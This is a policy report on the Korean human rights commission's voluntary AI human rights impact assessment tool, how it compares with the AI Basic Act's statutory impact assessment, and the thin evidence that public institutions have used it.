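# The AI human rights impact assessment tool of the National Human Rights Commission of Korea

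## What is the tool, and why did the Commission make it?

The AI human rights impact assessment tool (인공지능 인권영향평가 도구) is a questionnaire that the National Human Rights Commission of Korea issued in 2024. Public bodies and developers can use it to check how an AI system may affect people's rights. The AI Basic Act, Korea's framework law on AI, provides for a separate, newer assessment of effects on basic rights, which is easy to confuse with the Commission's tool. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the Science Ministry) released guidelines for that statutory assessment on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation.

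### The Commission

The Commission (국가인권위원회) is an independent state body that investigates, advises and makes recommendations on human rights. A 2001 Act created it, and it began work on 25 November of that year. According to the Asia Pacific Forum's *National Human Rights Commission of Korea*, the Commission's functions include investigating cases of discrimination, providing human rights education and monitoring how Korea carries out its treaties. The Forum is a regional network of human rights institutions, which the Commission joined in 2002.

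The Commission has worked on AI mostly through its advisory powers. Its *Annual Report 2022* traces these to Articles 19 and 25 of the Act, which allow it to address the authorities about laws, policies and practices that bear on human rights. It can make a recommendation (권고) or express an opinion (의견표명), neither of which is an order. Between 2001 and 2022 the Commission made 472 policy recommendations and expressed 697 opinions. The tool's history includes both forms.

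The Act also defines human rights broadly. Article 2, in the text of the Ministry of Government Legislation (법제처), *국가인권위원회법* (2022), covers the dignity, worth, freedoms and rights guaranteed by the Constitution and statutes, and those in the human rights treaties Korea has ratified and in customary international law. Under this definition, the Commission has as much reason to ask whether an AI system cuts someone off from welfare or a fair hearing as whether it leaks their data.

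### What a human rights impact assessment checks

A human rights impact assessment is a structured check of how a project may harm people's rights and what will be done to prevent or repair the harm. For example, an assessment could examine the machine-learning system that Korea's Social Security Information Service has contracted for, which looks for fraud in the use of social service vouchers. In *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the system among the public-sector projects they expect to significantly affect safety and human rights, though they did not examine how it works.

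If an agency were about to buy a system of this kind, a privacy review would cover whether the agency may lawfully use the claimants' records, who can see them and how long it keeps them. A technical check would cover how often the system is wrong and whether an intruder could tamper with it. The system could pass both and still do serious harm. If the agency suspends a voucher whenever the software flags a claimant, a disabled person flagged by mistake may lose her carer for weeks without learning that software was involved or how to object. If the mistakes fall mainly on people who use their vouchers irregularly because they are in and out of hospital, an acceptable average error rate will hide that pattern.

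A human rights impact assessment starts with those people. Assessors examine which of their rights are at stake, how severe the harm would be, whether some groups would be harmed more than others, and what remedy they would have. The solution may have little to do with the software. For example, the agency might keep the model as it is and require an official to speak to the claimant before any payment stops.

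Privacy is one of the rights such an assessment covers, so the two kinds of review overlap. In *인공지능과 헌법* (AI and the Constitution), the constitutional lawyer 이 (2022) proposed human rights impact assessment or a duty to explain to address AI's threat to people's control over their own data. Gaumond and Régis (2023), in *Assessing Impacts of AI on Human Rights*, were more concerned with what a focus on privacy and discrimination leaves out, and argued for human rights impact assessments designed specifically for AI.

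Korean public institutions already had some experience of general human rights impact assessment, and much of it came from the Commission. According to a chronology by the Korea Research Institute for Vocational Education and Training (한국직업능력연구원), the Commission recommended a human rights checklist to public institutions in September 2014. It followed this in August 2018 with a standard manual on "human rights management", which means building respect for rights into how an organisation is run. In the institute's four-stage plan, impact assessment is the second stage, after a public commitment to human rights and before measures to prevent and reduce harm.

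The results of one such exercise show why it would not work for AI. In 2022 the Korean Educational Development Institute (한국교육개발원) assessed itself against 214 indicators adapted from the Commission's manual. It answered "yes" to 159, marked two as needing work and set 53 aside as not applicable. Its score was 99.4, the figure one gets by leaving out the inapplicable items and giving half a mark for each of the two weak ones. The indicators covered the institute as an employer, a buyer and a provider of services: whether it discriminates in employment, allows a union, keeps the workplace safe and holds its suppliers to human rights duties. Because they assess the organisation and not the programs it runs, an organisation can do well on all of them and still run a program that treats outsiders unfairly. The score is also weak evidence that nobody is being harmed, because the institute gave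 it to itself.

### The 2022 guidelines

In 2020, two years before the Commission produced its own AI guidelines, its standing committee gave an opinion on a bill to promote the AI industry. Park reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* that the Commission saw a risk of discrimination, surveillance and other violations in the development of AI, and wanted the National Assembly to write human rights protections into such laws.

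It announced the Human Rights Guidelines on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2022. Its stated reason had to do with participation. AI affects the whole of society, the Commission explained, yet the people affected have no guaranteed chance to give their views or take part when others decide to introduce a system and how to run it. Cho, in *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines... Recommends Government Compliance*, gives the main headings:

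- human dignity, individual autonomy and diversity
- transparency and the obligation to explain
- the right to self-determination
- prohibition of discrimination
- AI human rights impact assessments
- risk grading and related laws and systems

The first four headings name values and rights that AI must respect, and the last two cover procedures for evaluating AI systems. Risk grading sorts systems by how dangerous they are, while an impact assessment looks closely at one system. The Commission made impact assessment part of its official standard for AI under the fifth heading, two years before it issued a questionnaire for carrying out such assessments.

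The Commission sent the guidelines as a recommendation to six authorities. It asked the Prime Minister to coordinate the ministries, oversee their AI policies in line with the guidelines and see to the necessary changes in the law. The other five were the Minister of Science and ICT and the heads of the Personal Information Protection Commission, the Korea Communications Commission, the Fair Trade Commission and the Financial Services Commission. The Commission asked them to base their own policies on the guidelines, revise the laws in their charge and supervise compliance. They were to supervise private companies as well as public institutions, so the call for impact assessments covered both.

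Cho's list does not include the Minister of the Interior and Safety. That ministry administers the law on electronic government and had drafted the only general guide for officials introducing AI, so the agencies most likely to need an impact assessment looked to it for instructions. The Prime Minister's coordinating role could in principle have made up for the omission.

### The gap between principle and practice

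Chang and colleagues cite a study by the Software Policy & Research Institute that found 3,870 AI contracts in a decade of Korean public procurement records up to 2022. Of the 420 institutions studied, 238 had introduced AI. The number of contracts rose from 107 in 2015 to 922 in 2022, and their yearly value rose from 93.8 billion won in 2016 to 1.08 trillion won in 2022. The institute did not sort the systems by risk, so its figures don't show how many could seriously affect someone's rights. Many were chatbots. Others handled emergency calls, analysed digital evidence for prosecutors or, like the voucher system, looked for fraud.

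The rules for introducing such systems were limited. Since a 2021 amendment, the Electronic Government Act has allowed agencies to provide services with AI. The accompanying guidelines require agencies only to "strive" to guarantee people the right to refuse an AI service, object or demand an explanation. This requirement covers only electronic government services, not the AI that agencies use in their internal work. When the Interior Ministry chooses which AI projects to fund, its criteria include feasibility, efficiency and the quality of the training data. A project can meet all the criteria without anyone considering whom it might harm.

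In April 2021 the Interior Ministry circulated a draft guide for officials that set out a better procedure, with an ethics review at the planning stage of an AI project and monitoring once the system was running. The guide was still a draft at the end of 2024. In April 2024 a presidential committee and the National Information Society Agency issued the first official guidelines on introducing AI in the public sector. These dealt only with "advanced AI", chiefly large language models. Their principles include protecting citizens' rights, but none of the six steps they set out for officials is a check on rights. The steps cover data security, the choice of cloud, model training, procurement, performance targets and maintenance. Chang and colleagues found no detailed explanation in the guidelines of how to identify or reduce a specific risk.

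Data protection law helped with part of the problem. The Personal Information Protection Act lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or demand an explanation of it. These rights do not cover the automatic administrative decisions that the General Act on Public Administration permits where officials have no discretion. People also have to know about a decision and challenge it themselves, whereas the agency is responsible for an impact assessment and can complete it before the system affects anyone.

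Chang and colleagues write for digital rights organisations that campaign for stricter rules, including mandatory human rights impact assessment, so it is no surprise that they judged the existing rules inadequate. But they reprint the provisions they criticise, and the procurement figures come from a research institute with no stake in the campaign. In *A Study on Implementation Plan for AI Service Impact Assessment*, Shin (2022), a researcher at the government's own information agency, also criticised the impact assessment Korea then had for AI services as rather broad and all-embracing. An assessment that broad is of limited use to an official deciding whether to approve a single system.

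Two cases show what could go wrong in the meantime. In a project to upgrade immigration control at Incheon Airport, the authorities gave facial recognition data to AI developers without the consent of the people concerned. Public institutions also adopted AI recruitment systems without properly assessing their risks or performance. A timely privacy review should have caught the problem at the airport. Such a review is less likely to catch problems with a recruitment system, which can handle applicants' data lawfully and still reject them for reasons nobody can reconstruct. A human rights questionnaire would prompt the institution to consider that possibility before buying the software. Chang and colleagues point out that people affected by public-sector AI usually cannot switch to another provider.

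### From guidelines to questionnaire, 2022–2024

After announcing the guidelines, the Commission took two years to produce a tool that an official could fill in. It began by commissioning a 2022 study on how to introduce AI human rights impact assessment (인공지능 인권영향평가 도입 방안 연구). *인권정책영향평가 등의 방법 및 지표개발 연구* (박, 한 and colleagues, 2022), a similarly named study that the Commission also paid for, covers methods and indicators for assessing the human rights effects of policy in general. According to its opening pages, the findings may differ from the Commission's position. The Commission had until then concentrated on how institutions run themselves, but in 2022 it was looking for ways to assess both government policy and AI systems.

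In 2023 the Commission published a book explaining the guidelines. The tool followed in 2024, along with a formal statement whose title translates as "Expression of opinion on applying the human rights impact assessment tool to protect human rights in the development and use of artificial intelligence" (인공지능 개발과 활용에 있어서 인권 보호를 위한 인권영향평가 도구 적용에 대한 의견표명). The Commission had issued the guidelines as a recommendation, but for the tool it used the other form, an expression of opinion. The statement is also narrower than the guidelines, covering the use of one tool rather than the whole range of principles that should govern AI.

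A handbook (해설서) to the tool came out the same year. The Commission has continued to discuss assessment methods since then. In September 2025 it held a conference on AI and human rights in Seoul with the Asia Pacific Forum and the European Union's delegation. The Asia Pacific Forum's *AI and human rights in focus at Seoul conference co-hosted by APF* lists practical methods of human rights impact assessment among the panel topics.

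## How does an assessment run, and what does it ask?

The sources found for this report do not include a full list of the tool's questions, or describe its stages or how it rates the severity and likelihood of harm. It is therefore unclear whether an assessment ends in a score, or whether any answer should stop a project.

Two other Korean documents cover related subjects but cannot substitute for the tool. The 2022 guidelines set out principles, but not the questions an official has to answer. The Science Ministry's 2026 guideline sets out stages (preparation, main assessment and follow-up) for the statutory impact assessment, not for the Commission's tool.

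The rating method would greatly affect which problems the tool can catch. The Korean Educational Development Institute's self-assessment gave every indicator the same weight. If an institution rated a hiring system that way, the total would barely drop if rejected applicants had no way to challenge the result. An institution that judged the severity of each problem separately could decide to delay the purchase for that reason alone.

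Methods from the Council of Europe and Ontario give some idea of how this kind of assessment can work. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing how AI systems may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA's supporting material includes lists of risk factors, grouped by whether they arise from the system's area of application, its design and development, or its deployment.

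To see how the sorting helps, suppose a Korean public institution wants to buy software that ranks job applicants. The area of application is already sensitive, because the ranking affects who gets a job. The design may add to the risk. If the vendor trained the model on the institution's past hires, and few of those were women, the software may mark down applicants with career breaks. Deployment may add to it too. Staff with 2,000 applications and a week to read them may open only the top 100, so the ranking would in effect reject everyone else, even if it was sold as advice.

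Different people need to fix these problems. The vendor can retrain the model and test it again on applicants with career breaks, but whoever runs recruitment has to make sure the institution's staff read low-ranked applications. Before signing the contract, the institution's leadership needs to decide whether to rank applicants by software at all. An assessment of the model alone would miss the last two points.

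The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024) concentrates on discrimination. It is meant to help developers and administrators of AI systems find and reduce discrimination, and meet their human rights obligations, throughout a system's life. The Law Commission of Ontario's *LCO and OHRC release Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* describes it as the first human rights impact assessment based specifically on Canadian human rights law. It would suit checking whether the ranking software disadvantages women or disabled applicants. The institution would have to check again after the purchase, since later applicants may differ from the first. The Korean Commission uses a broader definition of human rights, so an unexplained rejection could concern it even if the software treats every group alike. HUDERIA is broader still because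 it also covers democracy and the rule of law, though these probably matter less for hiring software than for a system used by courts or election authorities.

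## Does anyone have to use it?

No one has to use the tool. The Commission cannot order an authority to assess an AI system, and in 2024 it presented the tool in the weaker of the two forms open to it. The AI Basic Act has since introduced an impact assessment, but it only requires companies to make an effort to carry one out, and they can do so without using the Commission's questionnaire.

### What the Commission can require

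The Commission can give recommendations and opinions to private organisations as well as state agencies and local governments, under Article 25 of its founding law, the *National Human Rights Commission of Korea Act* (2020).

The head of an organisation that receives a recommendation must "respect and endeavor to implement" it, send the Commission a plan within 90 days, and give reasons if the organisation does not carry it out. An expression of opinion creates none of these duties. The six authorities to which the Commission recommended its 2022 guidelines therefore had to send it a plan, but no one had to respond to its 2024 opinion on the tool.

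Since an amendment in January 2022, the Commission has been able to check whether authorities have acted on its opinions, as well as its recommendations, and to publish what it finds. An agency that ignored the 2024 opinion could be embarrassed publicly but would not face a penalty.

Some institutions take the Commission's non-binding decisions seriously enough to challenge them in court. The head of the Seoul Facilities Corporation, which runs a taxi service for disabled people, sued to annul a Commission recommendation and appealed to the Supreme Court, which dismissed the appeal in *국가인권위원회권고결정취소* (2025).

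The Commission's strongest powers are to obtain information. Under Article 22, it can require an agency to hand over, without delay, materials it needs for its work. It could not make a city government assess a welfare system, but it could find out whether the city had done so by requesting the assessment. Under Article 20, ministries and local governments must also notify the Commission before they make or amend laws likely to affect human rights. This lets it comment on new AI rules but not block them.

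### What the AI Basic Act requires

The statutory impact assessment comes from Article 35 of the AI Basic Act, which the Science Ministry reprints in its *AI Impact Assessment Guideline* (인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인, 2026). An AI business operator that provides a product or service using high-impact AI "must make efforts" (노력하여야 한다) to assess its effects on people's basic rights beforehand. Because this is a duty to try, a company that started an assessment but ran out of time before launch would not clearly have broken the law.

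Operators have a firmer duty under Article 33 to check in advance whether their AI is high-impact. The lawyer Lee Geun-woo, in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a column on the new term "high-impact AI", stresses that this is an obligation. Under the two-part test he describes, the system must be used in an area listed in the Act, such as hiring, loans, medical devices, school assessment or public bodies' decisions about services, and its influence there must be serious. Software that corrects typing errors in applicants' CVs would fail the second part, but software that ranks the applicants may well pass it if the manager who signs the result simply copies the ranking. An operator in doubt can ask the Science Minister, who has 30 days to reply and can extend that once by up to 30 more.

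If the AI is high-impact, the operator must also take the safety measures in Article 34. These include managing risks, planning how to explain results as far as technically possible, protecting users and putting people in charge of oversight. Operators must keep evidence of these measures for five years under the decree reprinted in the Science Ministry's guideline on operators' duties, but they have no such duty for the records of an impact assessment.

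Some of these measures would help the people a human rights impact assessment is about. For example, a company that can explain a rejection has dealt with one likely complaint from applicants. But Article 34 protects "users", meaning those who receive the AI product or service, and the user of hiring software is usually the employer. The Act has a separate term, "affected person", for someone whose life, safety or basic rights the system seriously affects.

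The same distinction determines who should carry out the assessment. In the Science Ministry's example, a company builds a marking service on another firm's AI model and sells it to schools. The company should assess the service. The pupils are affected persons. The school is a user, so it has no duty under Article 35 to assess anything, even though it decides whether a teacher looks at the marks before they count.

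A public body that offers its own AI service may be an operator, while one that buys software for its staff is normally a user. When public bodies buy products, they must give priority consideration to those that have undergone an impact assessment. The supplier of the voucher-fraud system described earlier would probably have to make an effort to assess it. The agency suspending the vouchers would have to consider assessed products first, but it could still choose a cheaper one that nobody had assessed.

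This preference is the main incentive in Article 35. Public institutions' AI contracts were already worth over a trillion won in 2022, so the incentive could be strong, but only if agencies apply it. The government is also trying to get agencies to use more AI, and in May 2026 the Science Ministry proposed a scheme for confirming which AI products deserve priority in public procurement, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). If a product could win that status without an impact assessment, suppliers would have less reason to do one.

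Skipping the impact assessment is not among the grounds for an investigation or a fine. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the Science Ministry can investigate suspected breaches of Article 34 and order an operator to stop or correct them. An operator can be fined up to 30 million won if it defies such an order, fails to tell users in advance about high-impact or generative AI, or fails to appoint a required domestic agent.

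### The Science Ministry's assessment guideline

The Science Ministry's guideline of 22 January 2026 gives operators a method and a form. The operator describes the product and works out whom it may affect, including indirectly or unexpectedly. The operator then writes scenarios of what could go wrong, identifies the rights at stake in each, and rates the effect by scale, duration and likelihood.

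In one worked example, a hospital system trained on biased data uses homelessness to judge how urgent a case is. It recommends an alcohol programme for a patient with a brain haemorrhage, which delays treatment. The ministry rates the effect on the right to life as "very high" in scale and "medium" in likelihood. In practice, the operator would choose these ratings itself or hire someone to do so. A very high rating does not prevent a launch, because the follow-up measures are voluntary too.

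The ministry drew on the fundamental rights assessment in the EU's AI Act, the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, and UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment. The three groups of affected people and the scales for duration and likelihood clearly draw on UNESCO's assessment. The ministry says it wants Korean assessments to be compatible with international ones so that companies face fewer obstacles abroad. It does not mention the Commission's tool, which had been available since 2024.

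It allows operators to reuse the results of another assessment that has already covered a product's effects on basic rights. A company that had used the Commission's tool could therefore try to submit its answers. The ministry has not yet decided the conditions for recognising such results.

The ministry's guideline does cite the Commission's founding Act, to contrast the Act's broad definition of human rights with "basic rights", which are only the rights in the Constitution, including some that the Constitutional Court has derived by interpretation. The ministry also advises assessors not to treat human dignity or the pursuit of happiness as separate items, because it says these only fill gaps left by more specific rights. The Commission's 2022 guidelines, however, include human dignity under their first heading.

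A second worked example suggests how the narrower approach can affect an individual. An imaginary hiring service collects applicants' CVs and public social media posts and scores them. The ministry rates the possible effect on freedom of occupation as high, but the effect on the right to know as minor and unlikely, partly because a company's hiring decisions generally fall outside that right. It still suggests a procedure for explaining the main reasons to applicants who ask, though an operator that followed the ratings would have little reason to make this a priority.

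| | The Commission's tool | Statutory impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Public bodies and developers that choose to | The operator providing the product or service, or a third party it hires |
| Which systems | Any AI system they choose to check | High-impact AI; voluntary for other AI |
| Which rights | Human rights, which the Commission's Act defines to include treaty rights | Basic rights under the Constitution |
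| Participation of affected people | A concern behind the 2022 guidelines; no statutory duty | No duty to consult them in the January 2026 guideline |
| Publication | No statutory duty | The operator decides; the Science Ministry encourages it |
| Consequence of not assessing | No legal penalty | No fine, but no priority in public purchasing |

### The dispute over a stronger duty

The Commission had wanted human rights protections in AI legislation since its 2020 opinion, and in its 2022 guidelines it called for impact assessments of private as well as public systems. Article 35 partly achieves this, but campaigners who had worked for the same goal were not satisfied.

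Chang Yeo-kyung is executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, a Korean research and advocacy group. Seong-Yi Kim interviewed Chang on 5 January 2026 for *The Rights of the "Affected person"* (2026). The institute once complained to the Commission about Iruda, a chatbot that made abusive remarks about minorities, but the Commission rejected the complaint because Iruda was not human. The institute then pressed the Commission to take a position on AI, and later suggested that the Commission extend its impact assessments of public institutions to AI.

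By Chang's account, campaigners demanded human rights impact assessment in the AI bills, and it remained in the final Act under the name "impact assessment". They also helped to remove a principle of permitting AI first and regulating it afterwards. Chang counts both as gains, but argues that the assessment will be a formality unless the people affected by a system can take part, give their views and see how the assessor responded to them. A patient might point out, for instance, that nobody at the hospital can explain why the system moved her down the waiting list, a problem that the developers and lawyers who usually write the scenarios may never think of.

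Chang also wants the Commission involved. In Chang's view, the Science Ministry is good at security and technical safety, but it has kept the budget and staff for impact assessment to itself and its agencies. As a result, Chang argues, the draft rules concentrated on privacy and discrimination and neglected social rights such as labour and health.

The guideline published 17 days later partly addresses this criticism. It lists the right to health, with examples that include wrong treatment and injuries from industrial robots. But it defines that right as freedom from physical harm, which doesn't obviously cover a patient who cannot get care. The list also omits labour rights such as joining a union, though the ministry notes that it will need updating. The Commission's experience would be useful here, since its standard manual for public institutions already covers unions and workplace safety.

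The guideline offers less on participation. Operators may bring in outside experts, and the ministry recommends that they consider any comments they collect from stakeholders, but it does not tell them to seek out affected people. An amendment promulgated on 20 January 2026 strengthened protections for "AI-vulnerable groups" in impact assessments, according to DLA Piper. The Act defines these groups as people who have difficulty using AI products, so they do not include all affected people, such as a patient who uses AI easily but was misdiagnosed by a hospital's AI.

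The ministry's case for light rules is mostly about cost and duplication. In its guideline on operators' duties, it aims to encourage responsible AI while minimizing unnecessary burdens. A company that buys a system from a developer doesn't have to repeat most of the developer's safety measures unless it significantly changes the system. For impact assessments, the ministry similarly wants companies to find and fix problems themselves and to reuse work they have already done for other regulators, which would help a small firm selling to both Korea and Europe.

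Chang reports a different argument from industry. At a 2019 conference held by Seoul National University's AI policy initiative, someone from Google argued that people who wanted an accurate cancer-diagnosis tool would have to give up transparency. Even if that were true of a particular model, it would be a weak objection to impact assessment, because a hospital can ask who would be harmed by a missed tumour, and how a patient could get a second opinion, without knowing how the model reaches its results.

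The legal scholar Sangchul Park makes a stronger case against general AI rules in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). He argues that the harms AI causes differ from field to field and are hard to separate from the harms that each field's laws already cover, so a single set of rules is likely to regulate too much and duplicate existing law. Park also points to a wider retreat from such rules. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and that November the European Commission proposed delaying its rules on high-risk AI. Park discloses that Science Ministry grants helped fund his study, but he is quite critical of the ministry.

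Park and Chang object to much the same thing. Park argues that the ministry used its rule-making power to turn a law meant to protect affected persons into one that protects users, including businesses with a lot of control over how a system operates. Chang gives the example of a hospital that brings in a diagnostic tool and owes the patient no explanation. Chang also describes public institutions that were asked why they had turned an applicant down and could only answer that an outside company's software had given the person a B.

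Park and Chang also both favour more rules for particular sectors. Park wants to avoid duplication, while Chang thinks the AI Basic Act regulates too little to protect patients or workers. They would probably still disagree about whether assessment should be compulsory. But making Article 35 binding as it stands would not address their shared complaint, because the duty would still fall on the supplier and not on the hospital or employer using the system.

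### Enforcement and staffing

The government has promised a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines under the AI Basic Act. If the period began when the Act took effect, it would run until at least late January 2027. Lee points out that the duties already apply. The grace period makes little difference to impact assessments, for which there is no fine anyway. It matters more for Article 34, because an operator that fails to plan for explanations or human oversight faces little risk of action by the ministry for now.

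The people expected to run the system are also short of time. In *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직*, 최 (2026) reported from a parliamentary audit on 15 October that all eight National Information Society Agency staff working on high-impact AI have other duties. The agency's plan put the share of this work at about 30%. If that means 30% of each person's time, it comes to fewer than two and a half full-time posts for a field that includes hiring, lending, medicine and education.

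The lawmaker Kim Sun-min, who obtained the figures, argued that the rules would remain declarations without a dedicated unit and specialist staff. The agency's head, Kim Hyung-chul, accepted that staffing had fallen short and said he would consider adding more people. The eight staff do not include those at the Korea Information Society Development Institute, which the Science Ministry has chosen to advise companies on impact assessments.

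## Have public institutions used it?

A search found no report, ordinance, tender or press release in which a ministry, local government, public company or developer names the tool. Some may still have used it. The tool is voluntary, and an institution could fill in the questionnaire without publishing its answers.

The search also found no reply from the Science Ministry to the Commission's 2024 opinion. The ministry wasn't required to reply, and it may have done so privately. Its guideline on the statutory impact assessment doesn't mention the tool, although the section on other impact assessments would have been an obvious place to discuss it.

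### The Commission's plans

In its 2025 work plan, the Commission promised to distribute and improve the tool, revise the handbook, collect cases of use and study their effects. It listed the same work for 2026. The plan doesn't show that the Commission knew of any cases.

The digital rights chapter of the Commission's 2026 plan includes no task involving the tool. Instead, the Commission plans to work on a system for checking rights violations by AI and to review the rules under the AI Basic Act. The Commission may have dropped the tool, but it may also have finished revising the handbook, moved the work to another part of the plan, or decided to build the questionnaire into the new checking system.

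News reports about the Commission's plans for 2026 don't show whether public institutions have used the tool. The Commission discussed its work plan on 12 January, at its first plenary session of the year. According to Asia Business Daily's *National Human Rights Commission to Address Early Morning Delivery and AI Labor* (2026), the topics included early morning delivery work, the treatment of care workers and the effect of AI on labour rights. On 4 March the Commission announced four surveys it would commission that year. Asia Business Daily's *Human Rights Commission to Conduct Four Human Rights Situation Surveys in 2026* (2026) lists AI and labour rights among the subjects, along with human rights management by public enterprises.

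The survey of public enterprises seems more likely than the labour survey to produce evidence that institutions have used the tool. Researchers could ask each enterprise which AI systems it runs, whether anyone assessed them before launch, and by what method. The labour survey could help show which harms a questionnaire should cover when an employer uses software to rank applicants or set shifts. Neither survey is the study of the tool's effects that the Commission promised in 2025.

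The Commission was also busy with the AI Basic Act. In December 2025 it gave its view on the Science Ministry's draft decree for the Act, which it wanted to be a legal and institutional basis for protecting human dignity. In a *Korea CSO Joint Statement*, civil society groups urged the government to accept the Commission's recommendations. There is a good case for these priorities, because a better decree would affect every company the Act covers, while a voluntary questionnaire helps only where someone chooses to use it. Still, if the Commission isn't collecting examples of the tool's use, it is unclear who else would.

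### General assessments by public institutions

Many reports have "human rights impact assessment" (인권영향평가) in the title, but most are general assessments of an institution's own operations and main projects, like the Korean Educational Development Institute's. These don't count as use of the AI tool.

A 2024 draft report by 제주한의약연구원, a research institute for Korean medicine on Jeju, shows how the process works. The institute drew up its human rights plan in June and reported on a survey of its current practice in August. In September it carried out a "materiality assessment" (중대성 평가), in which an institution identifies its most serious human rights issues. Five members of its human rights management committee did the scoring between 25 November and 6 December. They checked the evidence for each indicator and could visit sites or interview people if needed.

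The scoring was much like the Korean Educational Development Institute's, but the assessors also left out indicators marked "no information". This category covered matters that might arise in future but on which the institute had no information yet.

That last category is reasonable for an institute that has, say, never had an overseas supplier, but it would be risky in an assessment of AI. Suppose an institution has bought recruitment software and never asked the vendor how it scores disabled applicants. If the assessors treated this as "no information", the institution's score would not fall, although its ignorance is the problem they should report.

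A public corporation's general assessment, *2023년 인권영향평가 결과 보고*, found that it met 144 of 154 indicators, needed to improve on eight and set two aside. The corporation scored 97.7 for its operations and 95 for its projects, which it combined into an overall 96.3, three points higher than the year before. Of the eight human rights issues it identified, it prioritised workplace safety, safety in its projects, and protecting the environment of local residents. A general assessment can therefore lead an institution to consider outsiders as well as staff. But the residents' concerns are about what the corporation does in a particular place, whereas a person wrongly turned down by software may not know there is anything to raise.

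The Korea Research Institute for Vocational Education and Training (한국직업능력연구원) published general assessments in November 2024 and December 2025, both after the tool came out. The opening chapters cover the background to human rights management, the procedure, the institute's activities at each stage and its materiality assessment, and none of their headings mentions AI. The institute could still have included AI among its indicators, since institutions can revise these from year to year, as the public corporation did after its 2022 assessment. But a question about AI in a review of a whole organisation would not be an assessment of a particular system. Good evidence of use would identify both the tool and the system, and ideally include what the institution changed as a result.

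Adopting internal AI ethics rules is also different from using the tool. In October, 이 (2026) reported in *공공기관에서 AI가 만든 결과물 검증 책임은 사람에게* that the Korea Institute for Advancement of Technology had adopted its own standards for using AI at work and received a mark certifying it as an "AI ethics compliance institution". The standards cover data management, checks on AI output and responsibility for AI use, and are meant to control risks such as personal data leaks and inaccurate output.

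Such rules can protect the public too. If an employee has to check an AI summary of a company's application against the original, the company is less likely to lose out because of a detail the AI invented. But these checks don't address whether the institute should use AI for that decision, or how the company could appeal. The institute's publicity also suggests that public bodies like to announce that they handle AI responsibly, so the lack of announcements about the Commission's tool is slightly stronger evidence that they haven't used it.

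### AI systems in need of assessment

Public institutions had many AI systems to assess. Chang and colleagues found that the police were developing and deploying intelligent CCTV, crime prediction, real-time analysis of people's behaviour and automated tracking. In social welfare, the government was promoting AI to find people who might qualify for help and to monitor the health of older people through connected devices. The Ministry of Education was preparing AI digital textbooks for 2025, despite objections from teachers and parents about poor consultation and the amount of pupils' data involved.

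Few of these systems would legally count as fully automated decision-making. Administrative law allows an agency to issue a fully automatic decision only where another law provides for it, and by late 2024 Chang and colleagues had found only one such provision, for accepting import declarations under a food safety law. More often, software probably alerts or advises an official, who then acts. If a camera system flags a man's behaviour as suspicious and an officer stops him, the officer has made the decision, so legal protections against automated decisions may not help the man much. An assessment before the police bought the system could have covered how often it flags innocent people and what officers should do when it does.

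Officials even lacked common standards for evaluating AI's performance. The Interior Ministry acknowledged in its 2021 draft guide that this made it hard for agencies to choose vendors and inspect finished projects. Officials who can't tell whether a system works are also poorly placed to judge whom its errors will hurt. When Chang and colleagues asked why the guide was still a draft, the ministry replied that it was working on a strategy to expand AI in the public sector and would prepare guidelines to go with it.

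The immigration identification system is the clearest example of harm that an early assessment might have prevented. The project, an upgrade of immigration control at Incheon Airport, predates the Commission's tool, so the authorities can't be faulted for not using it. Chang and colleagues object to the amount of biometric data involved and the lack of consent, and they argue that the authorities had no proper legal basis for using the data. These are campaigners' judgements, but travellers do have to show their faces at the border, whether or not they want a company to train AI on their photographs.

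Travellers' rights were at stake as soon as the authorities handed over the data for developers to build the system. An assessment just before launch would therefore have been too late. It had to take place before the transfer, while the authorities could still use fewer images, find volunteers or abandon the idea.

In the January 2026 interview, Chang set out three layers of rights that could guide such an assessment. The first concerns data, and includes people's right to know that AI is being trained on their information and to opt out. At the airport, this would have meant telling travellers about the plan and leaving out the images of those who refused. Under the second layer, which concerns algorithms, people should be able to get an explanation, companies should keep documentation, and regulators should have the power to investigate. A traveller mistaken by the system for someone else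 would need all of these to find out why officers had stopped her. The third layer covers long-term effects in each field. For border control, the assessors might consider whether the police would later want to use the same face data to search for people inside the country.

Chang and colleagues also complained that no one kept an overall record of public-sector AI, which made it hard to find out what systems existed and what they were for. They called for a register and for human rights impact assessments. The government has since acted on the call for a register. *행안부, 공공 AI법 이행 속도* (강, 10 November 2026) reported that the Interior Ministry had recently introduced rules for managing and publishing a list of services that use AI, a task created by a new law on public-sector AI.

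The list should make it easier to find out whether anyone uses the Commission's tool. Until now, outsiders have mostly had to wait for an institution to mention using it. With a published list, a journalist could pick a service, ask the agency for its assessment and report any refusal. The list will be less useful if agencies include only services the public deals with directly, such as chatbots, and leave out internal systems for predicting crime or detecting fraud. The ministry could require agencies to state in each entry whether they had assessed the system's effects on human rights, and which method they had used.
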